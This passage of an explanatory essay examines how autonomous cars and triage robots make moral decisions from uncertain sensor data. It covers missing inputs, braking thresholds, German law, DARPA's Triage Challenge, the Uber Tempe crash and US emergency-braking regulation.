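| Use force only against an attacker | Whether someone intends to attack | Behaviour, which is weak evidence of intention |

(The civilian status of a person whom an autonomous weapon has detected also depends on law and on what the person has been doing.)

The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, is unusual because the intention that matters is the agent's own. *According to Whose Morals?* (2025) lists four conditions that an action with a harmful side effect must meet. The action must not be wrong in itself, the agent must foresee the harm without intending it, the harm must not be the means to the good result, and the reason for accepting the harm must be proportionate. A reviewer could largely check the conditions about intention and means against the designers' plans before the car is on the road. Proportion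 depends on what is in the street, including how many people are in danger and how likely they are to be hurt.

Judging fault often requires all three kinds of fact. A car can measure a pedestrian's position, read the traffic light and look up the crossing on its map, and from these infer that she is probably crossing on red. But German civil law generally exempts children under ten from liability for accidents with motor vehicles, so the car would also have to estimate her age. Her reason for crossing could matter too, since she may have stepped out to help somebody who had fallen.

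### The Moral Machine's characters

The Moral Machine survey gave respondents facts that no car has, including certainty about who would die and whether a person on the crossing was a doctor, a criminal or a homeless person. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues reported the answers as nine preferences, listed below beside what a car can detect.

| Choice in the survey | What a car can detect |
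|---|---|
| More people or fewer | A count of those in view, without people hidden behind others or inside vehicles |
| Passengers or pedestrians | Position, and seat sensors for its own passengers |
| Staying on course or swerving | Its own planned path |
| People or pets | Usually clear at close range in good light |
| Young or old | A rough age band, from height, posture and face |
| Women or men | A guess from appearance |
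| Fit or unfit | A guess from body shape, which a coat can hide |
| Crossing legally or illegally | Signal, map and position, but not excuses |
| High or low social status | Hints from clothing at most |

Respondents' strongest preferences were for saving people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. A car can detect the features behind all three at least roughly. Social status is the hardest of the respondents' criteria to detect. *According to Whose Morals?* points out that respondents valued a doctor's life above a homeless person's, and warns that software which assigned values to lives might discriminate and face legal challenges. The software would also have to guess people's status, because an off-duty doctor looks like anyone else and a criminal past is not visible.

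Vision-language models might detect more of these features, because they can answer questions about a person without a special detector for each feature. Tests from 2025 give limited evidence of their reliability. *VLM-PAR* (2025) adapts such a model to recognise pedestrians' attributes and reports substantial gains on three standard image collections. One of these, PA100K, has only three age bands: under 18, 18 to 60 and over 60. People assigned the labels by looking at the pictures, so a perfect score would show only that the model agrees with them about how old someone looks.

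*VLM-PAR* also reports that its F1 score lags in some cases. F1 combines the share of people with a feature whom the model detects and the share of its detections that are correct, while mean accuracy averages the success rates for people with and without the feature. The two can differ greatly when a feature is rare. If 20 of 1,000 pedestrians have a feature, and a model is right about 90% of those who have it and 90% of those who don't, its mean accuracy is 90%. But it detects the feature in 18 people who have it and 98 who don't, so only 16% of its detections are correct, and its F1 score is 0.26 out of 1. A car that relied on these detections to give priority to people with the feature would usually give priority to someone without it.

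Behaviour is hard to recognise too. *Fine-Grained Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested more than 20 models on driving scenes. The best model scored 59 out of 100 on the behaviour of vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, and more than half of the models scored in the forties. Newer models probably do better. *Application of Vision-Language Model to Pedestrians Behavior and Scene Understanding* (2025) trained a small, efficient network on the answers of a large one, GPT-4V. In one example, the small network described a person as crossing and pushing a stroller, while GPT-4V had mentioned only the stroller. A stroller matters morally because there may be a baby in it whom no sensor can detect. But a few good examples do not give an error rate, and none of these three works reports how often a model correctly recognises a doctor, a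 pregnant woman or a homeless person.

### When the deciding fact is not among the inputs

Björn Lundgren (2021) shows in *Ethical machine decisions and the input-selection problem* that good reasoning cannot make up for a missing fact. He imagines a machine that applies the correct moral theory perfectly to any description of a situation. Three factors matter, A, B and C, but the machine receives only A and B. It will treat two situations that match in A and B as the same, even if C makes them morally different. It will also treat situations that differ in A and B as different, even if a difference in C makes them morally equivalent.

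Suppose the sensors do not measure a morally relevant fact, C, that reverses the right decision. If C is present in 30% of the situations that look identical to the machine, the machine will be wrong in at least 30% of those situations. A better algorithm cannot lower that minimum. Designers can lower it only by adding C, or something that predicts C, to the inputs.

Lundgren's example is a car that must hit either a child or a grandmother. He stipulates that in this situation, given the car's speed and other circumstances, the right choice is to spare the grandmother. If the choice were between the child and some other adult, the right choice would be to spare the child. The car can distinguish children from adults but not grandmothers from other adults. It therefore spares the child and hits the grandmother, which is the right decision on the information it has and the wrong one given the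 facts. (Lundgren is not arguing that grandmothers deserve priority. He took the pair from earlier writing on car crashes.)

He uses the example against what he calls the standard approach, in which one first works out what would be right if all the facts were known, then uses a theory of rational choice to handle the uncertainty. Keeling's formula, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, is one version. But the grandmother example poses little problem for Keeling, because a designer who knows that some adults are grandmothers can estimate how many and include that probability in the formula. The car would still sometimes hit the wrong person, but so would a car using any other method that lacked the fact.

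Lundgren's argument is stronger when nobody has thought of the missing factor, or when an input is false, because then there is no known probability to use. He also argues that the amount of uncertainty is itself morally relevant. How fast a car may drive depends on how reliably it can identify what is near its path, and someone must decide how reliable it has to be. Keeling could reply that a sufficiently detailed account of value would also settle this. But that account would have to cover things other than outcomes, such as whether people have a right not to be exposed to risk and whether the risks are fairly shared.

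Lundgren concludes that designers have to answer three questions together: which inputs the machine needs to decide correctly, how much uncertainty about its decisions is acceptable, and what they may give up to reduce that uncertainty. He calls this the *input-selection problem* and complains that writers on the ethics of crashing mostly discuss what a car should do with facts they assume it has.

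### What more information costs

Being a grandmother is a fact about family history. A simple program could classify old women as grandmothers, but some grandmothers are 45 and some old women have no grandchildren. Lundgren suggests that the car would need face recognition and access to a database of family relationships to do much better. That might work, but it would make every car part of a mass surveillance system.

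How much privacy people lose depends on the kind of fact. A lidar can measure a person's height as 1.1 metres without identifying them, and the car can delete the measurement a second later. Estimating age from a face requires a clear picture. Facts about a person's past usually require the car to identify that person, and somebody must already have collected the records. People on the pavement cannot opt out by declining to buy the car, and many of them get nothing in return.

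Restricting cars to data that looks harmless does not fully protect privacy, because sensitive facts can be inferred from such data. Lundgren cites research that used people's Facebook "likes" to predict their political leaning, their sexuality and whether their parents had separated before they were 21. Records of where cars detected particular pedestrians could reveal just as much. Processing images inside the car and deleting them immediately would reduce the danger considerably, but would not help with facts that can only come from a database.

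Lundgren's rule of thumb is that more inputs also make a decision harder to explain. Ten yes-or-no facts can combine in 1,024 ways, and 20 in more than a million. Calling this a rule of thumb seems right, because one well-chosen input can replace several obscure ones. He thinks explanations matter especially when people want to appeal a decision or find out who was responsible for a crash.

Extra inputs also take time to process, and the car keeps moving while it looks up a face. Lundgren points out that a machine with more inputs may therefore do worse by its own moral standard. For example, a rule might permit an action only if the probability of breaking a moral constraint is below some limit. A machine with few inputs might calculate a rough probability that falls on the correct side of the limit, while one with many might still be calculating when it has to act. Engineers can let the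 car ignore inputs that arrive late, but they then have to decide which facts it may do without.

### Facts that German law excludes on purpose

Some facts are missing because lawmakers want machines to ignore them. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. In unavoidable accidents, Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It also prohibits offsetting victims against each other, although programming cars to reduce the number of injuries in general may be justifiable under the rule.

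A 2021 amendment to the German Road Traffic Act requires driverless cars to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the car cannot avoid endangering one life or another, the system must not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. The ban on weighing lives this way has roots in constitutional law. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a statute that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state would have been treating the innocent passengers as mere objects.

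Sensor limits are harmless when the missing fact is a person's sex, occupation or wealth, because a car in Germany may not use those facts anyway. A better camera would therefore make no difference there in the Moral Machine's dilemmas about social status.

The number of people is different, because the commission left room for reducing injuries, but cars often count people wrongly. If a detector misses each person with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, and compares a group of five people with a group of four, it will count more people in the group of five in about 71% of cases, the same number in both groups in 24%, and fewer in the group of five in almost 6%. In reality, people in a group hide each other, so the errors are not independent and the count may be worse. Sensors may also be unable to detect whether a bus with dark windows holds one person or 50.

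According to bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation, existing guidelines and laws protect vulnerable road users and also bar decisions based on personal characteristics. These requirements can conflict. German traffic regulations require drivers to slow down and be ready to brake near children, elderly people and people who need help. A driverless car has to follow the same rules, so it must try to recognise a child at the roadside in order to slow down, but it must disregard the child's age if a collision with one person or another becomes unavoidable.

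Rule 9 also says that people who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who do not. To follow this, a car needs to know who took part. Position gives a good first guess, since the car's passenger did and someone sitting outside a café probably didn't. It says little about which of two drivers caused a skid. (Some motion planners include fault as a term in their formula, and their designers have to supply it from traffic rules.)

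A car can treat people differently by age without any rule that mentions age. If its detector misses children more often than adults, as the tests of pedestrian detectors found, children get less protection even though the planner gives every detected person the same weight. To check for this unfairness, a manufacturer has to label its test images by age, even though the law keeps age out of the car's decisions.

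### Triage robots

In medical *triage*, rescuers sort casualties by how urgently they need treatment, and the rules rely much more on facts that instruments can measure. START, a common American method, gives priority to casualties who cannot walk and who either breathe more than 30 times a minute, have no pulse at the wrist or cannot follow simple commands. *ATRACT* (2026), which describes a robotic system for battlefields, lists the priorities of military first aid as stopping severe bleeding, keeping the airway open and evacuating casualties quickly. Triage rules also deliberately exclude people's pasts. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons justify treating one wounded soldier before another, so a robot does not need to know which side a casualty fought on or who started the battle.

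Sensors do not measure everything that matters in triage. Many triage systems have a category for people who are unlikely to survive with the help available, and whether someone belongs in it depends on how many medics there are and who else is hurt. A robot that works without touching anyone also cannot feel for a pulse.

*A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (Hughes, Hussing et al., 2025) describes how a team at the University of Pennsylvania used robots to assess casualties without touching them. A drone finds people from above, and wheeled robots drive up to them. One method estimates heart rate from about 300 video frames, using the slight changes in skin colour as blood pulses through the skin. The team also tested radar for measuring heart rate and breathing from small movements of the body. A loudspeaker plays instructions, a microphone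 records the reply, and a vision-language model looks for injuries. Measuring vital signs takes 10 to 15 seconds per person, which is longer than a car has in an emergency.

Even here the software has to make inferences, because someone who doesn't answer may be unconscious, deaf or unable to understand English. It also treats two sightings less than two metres apart as the same casualty, so it could count two people lying side by side as one.

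Hughes and colleagues built their robots for the Triage Challenge, a competition run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency. In the first event, in 2024, six of the 11 teams scored nothing in at least two of their three runs, according to the results in DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events*.

The most detailed results come from the team that finished fourth. In *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage*, Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues (2026) analysed two runs with 20 casualties, played by volunteers and mannequins. For each casualty, the robots had to report nine signs, including severe bleeding, breathing trouble, wounds and alertness. The separate detectors produced only 55 of the 180 required reports, and 25 were correct (14% of the 180). The researchers then added a *Bayesian network*, a set of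 linked probabilities that software can use to infer a missing sign from the signs it has. With the network, the system produced 171 reports, and 96 were correct (53% of the 180).

This is Lundgren's missing factor with a partial remedy, since A and B provide some evidence about C. Three emergency-medicine experts described the links in words, which the engineers converted into probabilities. A "strong" link, such as the one between losing a leg and severe bleeding, received a probability between 0.8 and 0.95. No suitable data existed for calculating these probabilities, so their calibration is unknown.

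| Sign | Detectors alone: right / attempted | With the network: right / attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Severe bleeding | 6 / 12 | 12 / 19 |
| Breathing trouble | 5 / 6 | 16 / 19 |
| Head injury | 0 / 0 | 15 / 19 |
| Response to speech | 3 / 8 | 7 / 19 |
| All nine signs | 25 / 55 | 96 / 171 |

The improvement is less impressive than it looks. The network was right about 15 heads without any detector report about a head, so those answers rest on the experts' general expectations and on clues from other signs. Always answering with the most common condition might have done as well, but Rusiecki and colleagues compare the network only with random guessing, which is easier to beat. For severe bleeding, the most urgent sign on the list, 12 correct answers out of 19 is not far above the 50 percent expected from a coin toss. The number of wrong reports also rose from 30 to 75. The 2024 scoring rules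 took no points away for errors, so guessing was always the better strategy. In the field, a wrong guess that sends a medic to the wrong casualty first may delay care for someone who needs it sooner.

In 2025 DARPA began to deduct points for wrong reports. DARPA's *Systems Competition* lists four points for a correct report on severe bleeding and minus two for a wrong one. Under this rule, guessing still raises a team's score on average whenever the chance of being right is above one in three, and a coin toss gains one point on average. The event also added darkness, smoke and casualties who walked around. The winning team, DART, scored 536 at a simulated plane crash and 192 in a night ambush, but UAS-DTU scored higher in the ambush (278) than at the crash (109), so darkness cannot explain the whole difference between DART's scores.

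The finals of the DARPA Triage Challenge took place in Texas in November 2026. *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) describes the scenario as a tornado at an open-air market with 54 casualties, some in collapsed buildings and basements. RoboScout, a University of Maryland team with drones and three four-legged Spot robots, won the grand prize of $1.5 million. In separate tests of single skills, DARPA gave another team, DART, the prizes for finding casualties, rapid triage and assessing injuries, and gave RoboScout the prize for vital signs. DARPA's list of winners contains no scores, so it does not show how often either team's robots were right.

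DARPA based 20% of the grand prize score on the share of severely injured casualties whom medics treated in time, and most of the rest on how quickly and accurately the robots found and sorted them. Medics worked alongside the robots and could examine casualties by hand, so they had a chance to correct a robot's wrong guess about bleeding before anyone acted on it.

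## When to act on an uncertain detection

A self-driving car in traffic has to act on an uncertain detection without a person checking it first. If the software estimates a 5% chance that the shape ahead is a person, the car must either brake or drive on. Its designers therefore have to set an *action threshold* in advance, which is the lowest probability at which the car will brake.

### Where the threshold comes from

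Suppose the car can only brake hard or drive on. Let p be the probability that a person is in its path, M the cost of driving on when someone is there (a miss), and F the cost of braking when nobody is (a false alarm). Assume for now that braking always prevents the collision and that correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of driving on is p × M, and the expected cost of braking is (1 − p) × F. Braking is better when

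p × M > (1 − p) × F

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

The threshold depends only on how bad hitting a person is relative to a needless stop. If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is a probability of 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.001. Of every 1,001 detections exactly at that threshold, one is a person, so the car makes 1,000 needless stops for each real hazard. The overall ratio is lower because many detections are well above the threshold.

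| A miss is worse than a false alarm by a factor of | Brake above | Most needless stops per real hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 10 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 100,000 |

Designers often discard detections at much higher confidence levels than these. If a detector's confidence were an accurate probability, braking only above 75% would mean treating a needless stop as three times as bad as hitting a person, which presumably no designer believes. But confidence figures are rarely accurate near 0.1%, and a car receives many of them. If it tracks 20 objects and updates each ten times a second, it gets 200 reports a second. Even if only one harmless report in 10,000 crossed the threshold, the car would brake needlessly every 50 seconds. This is why many systems wait for several matching detections.

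Braking often makes a collision less severe without preventing it. If it removes a share e of the harm, the threshold becomes F ÷ (F + e × M). If M is 1,000 times F and braking removes only a tenth of the harm, the threshold rises from 0.1% to about 1%, so the car should still brake hard for a 2% chance that a person is there.

A car can also brake gently, which gives it two thresholds. Suppose that when nobody is there, gentle braking does 0.05 units of harm and hard braking does 1. When somebody is there, gentle braking prevents half the harm and hard braking prevents all of it. With M at 1,000, the car should drive on if the probability that somebody is there is below 0.01%, brake gently between 0.01% and 0.19%, and brake hard above that. Gentle braking is justified on such weak evidence because it does little harm when nobody is there.

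### Putting numbers on the two costs

Both F and M combine facts with moral judgements. For example, how often a needless stop leads to a rear-end crash is a factual question, but deciding how many neck injuries are as bad as one death requires a moral judgement. Some philosophers deny that any number of neck injuries could be as bad as a death.

Suppose a designer measures both harms in deaths and assumes that half of all misses kill someone, so M is 0.5. The table shows the threshold for two views about injuries and two kinds of traffic.

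| Share of needless stops that injure someone | An injury is 1/100 as bad as a death | An injury is 1/10 as bad as a death |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (light traffic) | 0.002% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 50 (dense traffic) | 0.04% | 0.4% |

The moral judgement changes the threshold for braking by a factor of ten in either kind of traffic. Because the facts change it by a factor of 20, a single fixed threshold would often be wrong. A car with a rear-facing sensor could brake more readily when no one is behind it.

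Hard braking endangers the people behind because they need time to react. If both cars brake equally hard, the gap between them must be at least the distance the second car travels before its driver reacts. At 50 km/h, a driver who takes 0.7 seconds needs 9.7 metres, and a distracted driver who takes 1.5 seconds needs 20.8 metres. Many drivers in towns leave less than that. Standing bus passengers and people without seat belts can be hurt even if nothing hits the vehicle.

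The passenger and the following driver also bear most of the harm from false alarms, while a miss harms the pedestrian, who may get no benefit from the car. A formula that adds up the harms ignores who bears them. Customers complain to the manufacturer about needless stops, but most of them will never experience a miss, so a company that listened only to its customers would set the threshold too high.

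### Braking now or waiting for another reading

Another sensor reading improves the estimate, but the car keeps moving while it waits. As long as it can still stop in time, waiting does almost no harm. On the wet street, a car travelling at 50 km/h that slows by 5 metres per second every second needs 19.3 metres to stop once the brakes take effect. If braking now would take effect 30 metres from the shape, the car has 10.7 metres to spare, or about 0.77 seconds at its current speed. At ten readings a second, it can take seven more before it has to decide.

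Now suppose the shape appears later, so that the car is only 20 metres from it when the brakes could first take effect. The car can still stop if it brakes immediately. The table shows what happens if it waits, assuming that harm grows with the square of the impact speed and equals 1,000 at 50 km/h.

| Wait before braking | Speed on reaching the shape | Harm if it is a person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 km/h | 0 |
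| 0.1 s | 9 km/h | 35 |
| 0.3 s | 21 km/h | 179 |
| 0.5 s | 28 km/h | 323 |
| 1.0 s | 41 km/h | 683 |

Suppose a needless stop counts as a loss of 1, and the next reading is as reliable as before, reporting "pedestrian" for 80% of real people and 10% of other things. If the probability of a person is 20%, braking now has an expected loss of 0.8, because there is an 80% chance that nobody is there. Even a "no pedestrian" report would lower the probability only to 5%, which is still about 50 times the threshold for braking, so the next reading has no value because the car would brake either way. Waiting a tenth of a second for it would lead to the same needless stops and add a 20% chance of a loss of 35 from braking late, for a total expected loss of 7.8.

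If the probability is only 0.2%, braking now costs almost exactly 1. Waiting a tenth of a second can go wrong in three ways:

- Nobody is there, but the software reports a person and the car brakes: 0.998 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.10
- A person is there and the software reports them, but the car brakes late: 0.002 × 0.8 × 35 = 0.06
- A person is there, the software does not report them and the car drives on: 0.002 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 0.40

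The total is 0.56, so waiting is better. If the reading took half a second, late braking would add 0.52 instead of 0.06, raising the total to 1.02. Braking immediately would then be slightly better. With these figures, waiting a tenth of a second is worthwhile only if the probability is below about 0.4%. If errors in successive frames are related, the second reading provides less information and the limit is lower.

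QMDP, the approximation that assumes the machine will see the true state at the next step, gets some of these choices wrong. When the probability of a person is 2%, it gives a loss of 0.70 for waiting and 0.98 for braking, so the car waits. The actual loss from waiting is 1.68, because the next reading will not rule out a person and the car will have to brake anyway.

### The Tempe crash

When choosing between braking and waiting, Uber's self-driving division built a one-second wait into its test cars. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of those cars, a modified Volvo XC90, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lighting. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's records to reconstruct what the software did. The table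 is based on the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and along the next lane, alternating |
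| 2.6 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Radar first detected Herzberg, and lidar supplied all the later labels. The software kept changing her label but never labelled her as a pedestrian. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, whenever an object's label changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path. A single position gives no direction of travel, so the software repeatedly treated Herzberg as stationary while she was walking across the road.

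When a label lasted long enough, the software combined the object's track with an assumed goal. It assumed that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would follow it. The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only if it kept labelling the person as a pedestrian.

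The sensors had therefore detected her in time, but the software discarded the information that mattered. The car was about 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision, and moderate braking of 3 metres per second every second would have stopped it in 67 metres. The software also didn't need to classify her before braking, because anything moving sideways into the lane is a reason to slow down, whether it is a vehicle, a bicycle or a person.

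At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around the object. At 1.2 seconds, that plan no longer worked and the software recognised an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that required braking beyond set limits on deceleration (7 metres per second squared, or m/s²) and on its rate of increase (5 m/s² per second). The software then suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not warn the operator when this delay began. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause needless extreme manoeuvres.

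After the delay, the software would brake up to its limits if that could prevent the collision. If not, it would only sound an alert and slow the car gradually, rather than brake as hard as it could to make the impact less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h. The threshold formula does not support withholding harder braking when it cannot prevent a collision, because braking that removes even a tenth of the harm is worthwhile at quite low probabilities.

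The NTSB's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect immediate braking could have had. The car travelled about 22 metres between the moment the software detected the emergency and the impact. Tempe police determined that it could have slowed at an average of 0.92 g (9.0 m/s²) on that road. The idealised results below assume that the brakes worked perfectly and, unless stated otherwise, that the software started braking 1.2 seconds before impact without further delay.

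| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 63 km/h |
| Uber's limits, without the one-second delay | 56 km/h |
| The same maximum, with a build-up of 20 m/s² per second | 37 km/h |
| 0.92 g after 0.2 seconds for the brakes to respond | 23 km/h |
| 0.92 g instantly | Stops about 1.6 m short |

Removing only the delay would have achieved little, because Uber strictly limited how quickly braking could build up. But the car covered almost 19 of the 22 metres during the delay, so even full braking afterwards would have reduced the impact speed only to about 58 km/h.

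Uber had some reason to worry about sudden braking. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars while they were driving themselves, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though the count doesn't show how many of these followed a needless stop. Uber relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies, which would have made a missed emergency less dangerous if the operator had been watching.

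While the Uber test car was moving on public roads that evening, its operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down again six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her distraction as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, as well as Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

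The Volvo's own emergency braking system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. After the crash, Volvo simulated what its system would have done in 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. Even with no response from the driver, it avoided the collision in 17 variations, because the slower car gave Herzberg time to get out of its path. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h).

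Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors. The 20 variations are also not equally likely, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. Still, Uber's software recognised an emergency only about 0.2 seconds later than the simulated system began to brake, and then suppressed its own braking for a second.

By the time Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, it had removed the delay and allowed emergency braking even when it could only reduce an impact. It had also raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase, to 20 m/s² per second, and kept Volvo's system switched on. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when it changed the object's label. Uber replayed the recorded sensor data through a newer version, which labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. The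 developers already knew about the crash they were testing for, which weakens this evidence. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but it tested at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h), well below the car's speed in the Tempe crash.

### A rescue robot that kept switching targets

Frequent reassessment can also waste time when the sensor data are good. Alan Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu demonstrated this in *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014) with small wheeled robots, one acting as the rescuer and others standing in for people heading towards a hole. About twice a second, the rescuer's program simulated the possible next moves and chose the one with the best predicted result. To save a robot, the rescuer moved into its path to make it turn away.

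The method worked with one robot in danger. With two, the rescuer saved neither in 14 of 33 trials (42%). In the other 19, it saved one or occasionally both. The two robots were in almost equal danger, so small movements kept changing which rescue the program ranked higher. The rescuer turned back and forth between them, losing time without making progress towards either, until it was too late to save them.

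Better sensors would not have solved the problem, because a tracking system supplied the robots' positions. The program gave no weight to the choice it had already made, much as Uber's software gave none to an object's earlier positions when its label changed. One remedy is for the program to switch only if the new choice is better by a minimum margin. If the margin is too large, however, the rescuer will keep heading for a robot it can no longer save.

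The experiment is old, and its robots and program were far simpler than a modern car. But planners that recalculate many times a second can still alternate between two nearly equal manoeuvres, so many penalise changing the plan.

### Needless braking on the road

Needless braking has itself become a safety problem because most new cars now have automatic emergency braking. In April 2024, NHTSA upgraded an investigation into about 3 million Hondas after drivers said their cars had braked for no reason. It had received 2,876 complaints, along with reports of 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related (Carrier Management, 2024). There were more injury incidents than crashes, so the braking alone apparently hurt some people.

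NHTSA escalated a second Honda case in January 2025, covering about 295,000 Insight and Passport cars. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) lists 475 reports, three of which allege a crash. Honda suggested that some customers did not understand the system's limitations. Many owners complained that dealers could not reproduce the braking or had told them it was normal. Both accounts could be true if the system has a low threshold for braking, because it will then sometimes brake for nothing even when it works as designed.

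The Tesla investigation that NHTSA closed in the summer of 2026 involved many more reports but much less harm. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) lists 25,900 reports and no crashes or injuries. The braking came from cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, not the separate emergency braking system. Cars typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds on fast roads, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Drivers overrode the braking with the accelerator.

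Some of the data matched Tesla's switch to cameras alone. The company released software updates in February and March 2022, and by 2025 incidents had fallen to 19 a year. NHTSA noted that closing the case did not mean it had ruled out a defect.

The difference between the Honda and Tesla cases suggests that the harm from a false alarm depends heavily on how hard the car brakes and whether the driver can override the braking. However, the counts aren't enough to estimate F, because drivers don't report every needless stop, and some of the reported stops may have been responses to real hazards that the driver didn't notice. The reports also don't show whether reducing false alarms led to more misses. A manufacturer can almost always eliminate needless braking by raising the threshold, so regulators need figures for both false alarms and misses.

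### The US emergency-braking rule

In 2021, Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to set minimum standards for crash-avoidance technology. NHTSA issued the resulting rule, Standard No. 127, in May 2024. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports the agency's estimate that the rule would prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries a year. If one needless hard stop in 1,000 injured somebody, 24 million extra stops a year would cancel out the reduction in injuries.

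The regulation *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR) covers both missed detections and false alarms, but in different ways. It requires a car to brake automatically for pedestrians at speeds between 10 and 73 km/h. In track tests, the car must avoid touching a pedestrian dummy, including in the dark. A separate test for false alarms uses harmless objects, such as a steel plate lying on the road. In that test, automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) to the deceleration that the driver's own braking would produce.

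A car can pass both tests and still brake needlessly in traffic, because the rule does not limit how often this happens. The tests take place on dry surfaces without rain or fog, and never with the car driving towards a low sun, so manufacturers still choose the action threshold for most real conditions. Drivers generally can't reduce false alarms at the risk of missing more pedestrians, because the rule bars manufacturers from giving them a control that turns the system off or weakens it below the standard. Exceptions include police vehicles and towing.

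Carmakers asked NHTSA to reconsider its automatic emergency braking rule. The Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) describes the small changes the agency made in November 2024, which included correcting an error in the test with a partly hidden pedestrian. The carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, called the decision "disastrous" and predicted that the rule would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive without really improving safety. It sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the following month while the new administration reviewed the rule.

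On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the deadline for large manufacturers to meet its automatic emergency braking mandate from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. Although the announcement is titled *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the 2029 date remains in force unless the agency adopts the proposal. NHTSA's preliminary tests of 2025 models found that current systems could not consistently avoid contact at high speed, when a car has the least time for another sensor reading, or in low light, when its camera images are weakest.

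*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous to everyone on the road. Nearly all new cars already have automatic emergency braking, so the dispute is about how well it must work. In early December, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety announced that 20 manufacturers had met a voluntary pledge to fit emergency braking to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds (*Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment*, 2026).

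NHTSA has asked the public for data on false-positive braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. Comments are due within 60 days of the proposal's publication in the Federal Register. Manufacturers hold most of the relevant data, including how often their systems brake and how often drivers override them.

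## Absolute prohibitions when the facts are only probable

A car that sets its braking threshold by weighing the harm of a miss against that of a false alarm gives hitting someone a finite weight, even if that weight is very large. Many people believe instead that certain kinds of act are wrong whatever good they would do, a view called *absolutism*. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, cites Kant, who thought this about breaking promises, and Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought it about knowingly punishing an innocent person. The obvious absolute rule for a machine is "Never kill an innocent person", but a machine has only probabilities that somebody is there, that the person is innocent and that a given action will kill them.

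### Right given the facts and right given the evidence

Suppose a car drives over a closed cardboard box that all its sensor readings indicate is empty, but a child is hiding inside. The philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished two senses in which an act like this can be wrong. According to the definition that Lundgren quotes, an act is wrong in the *fact-relative* sense when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense "if we knew all of the morally ...". An act is wrong in the *evidence-relative* sense when it is wrong given what the available evidence supports. Driving over the box was wrong in the fact-relative sense because a child was inside, but not in the evidence-relative sense, because the evidence supported driving on.

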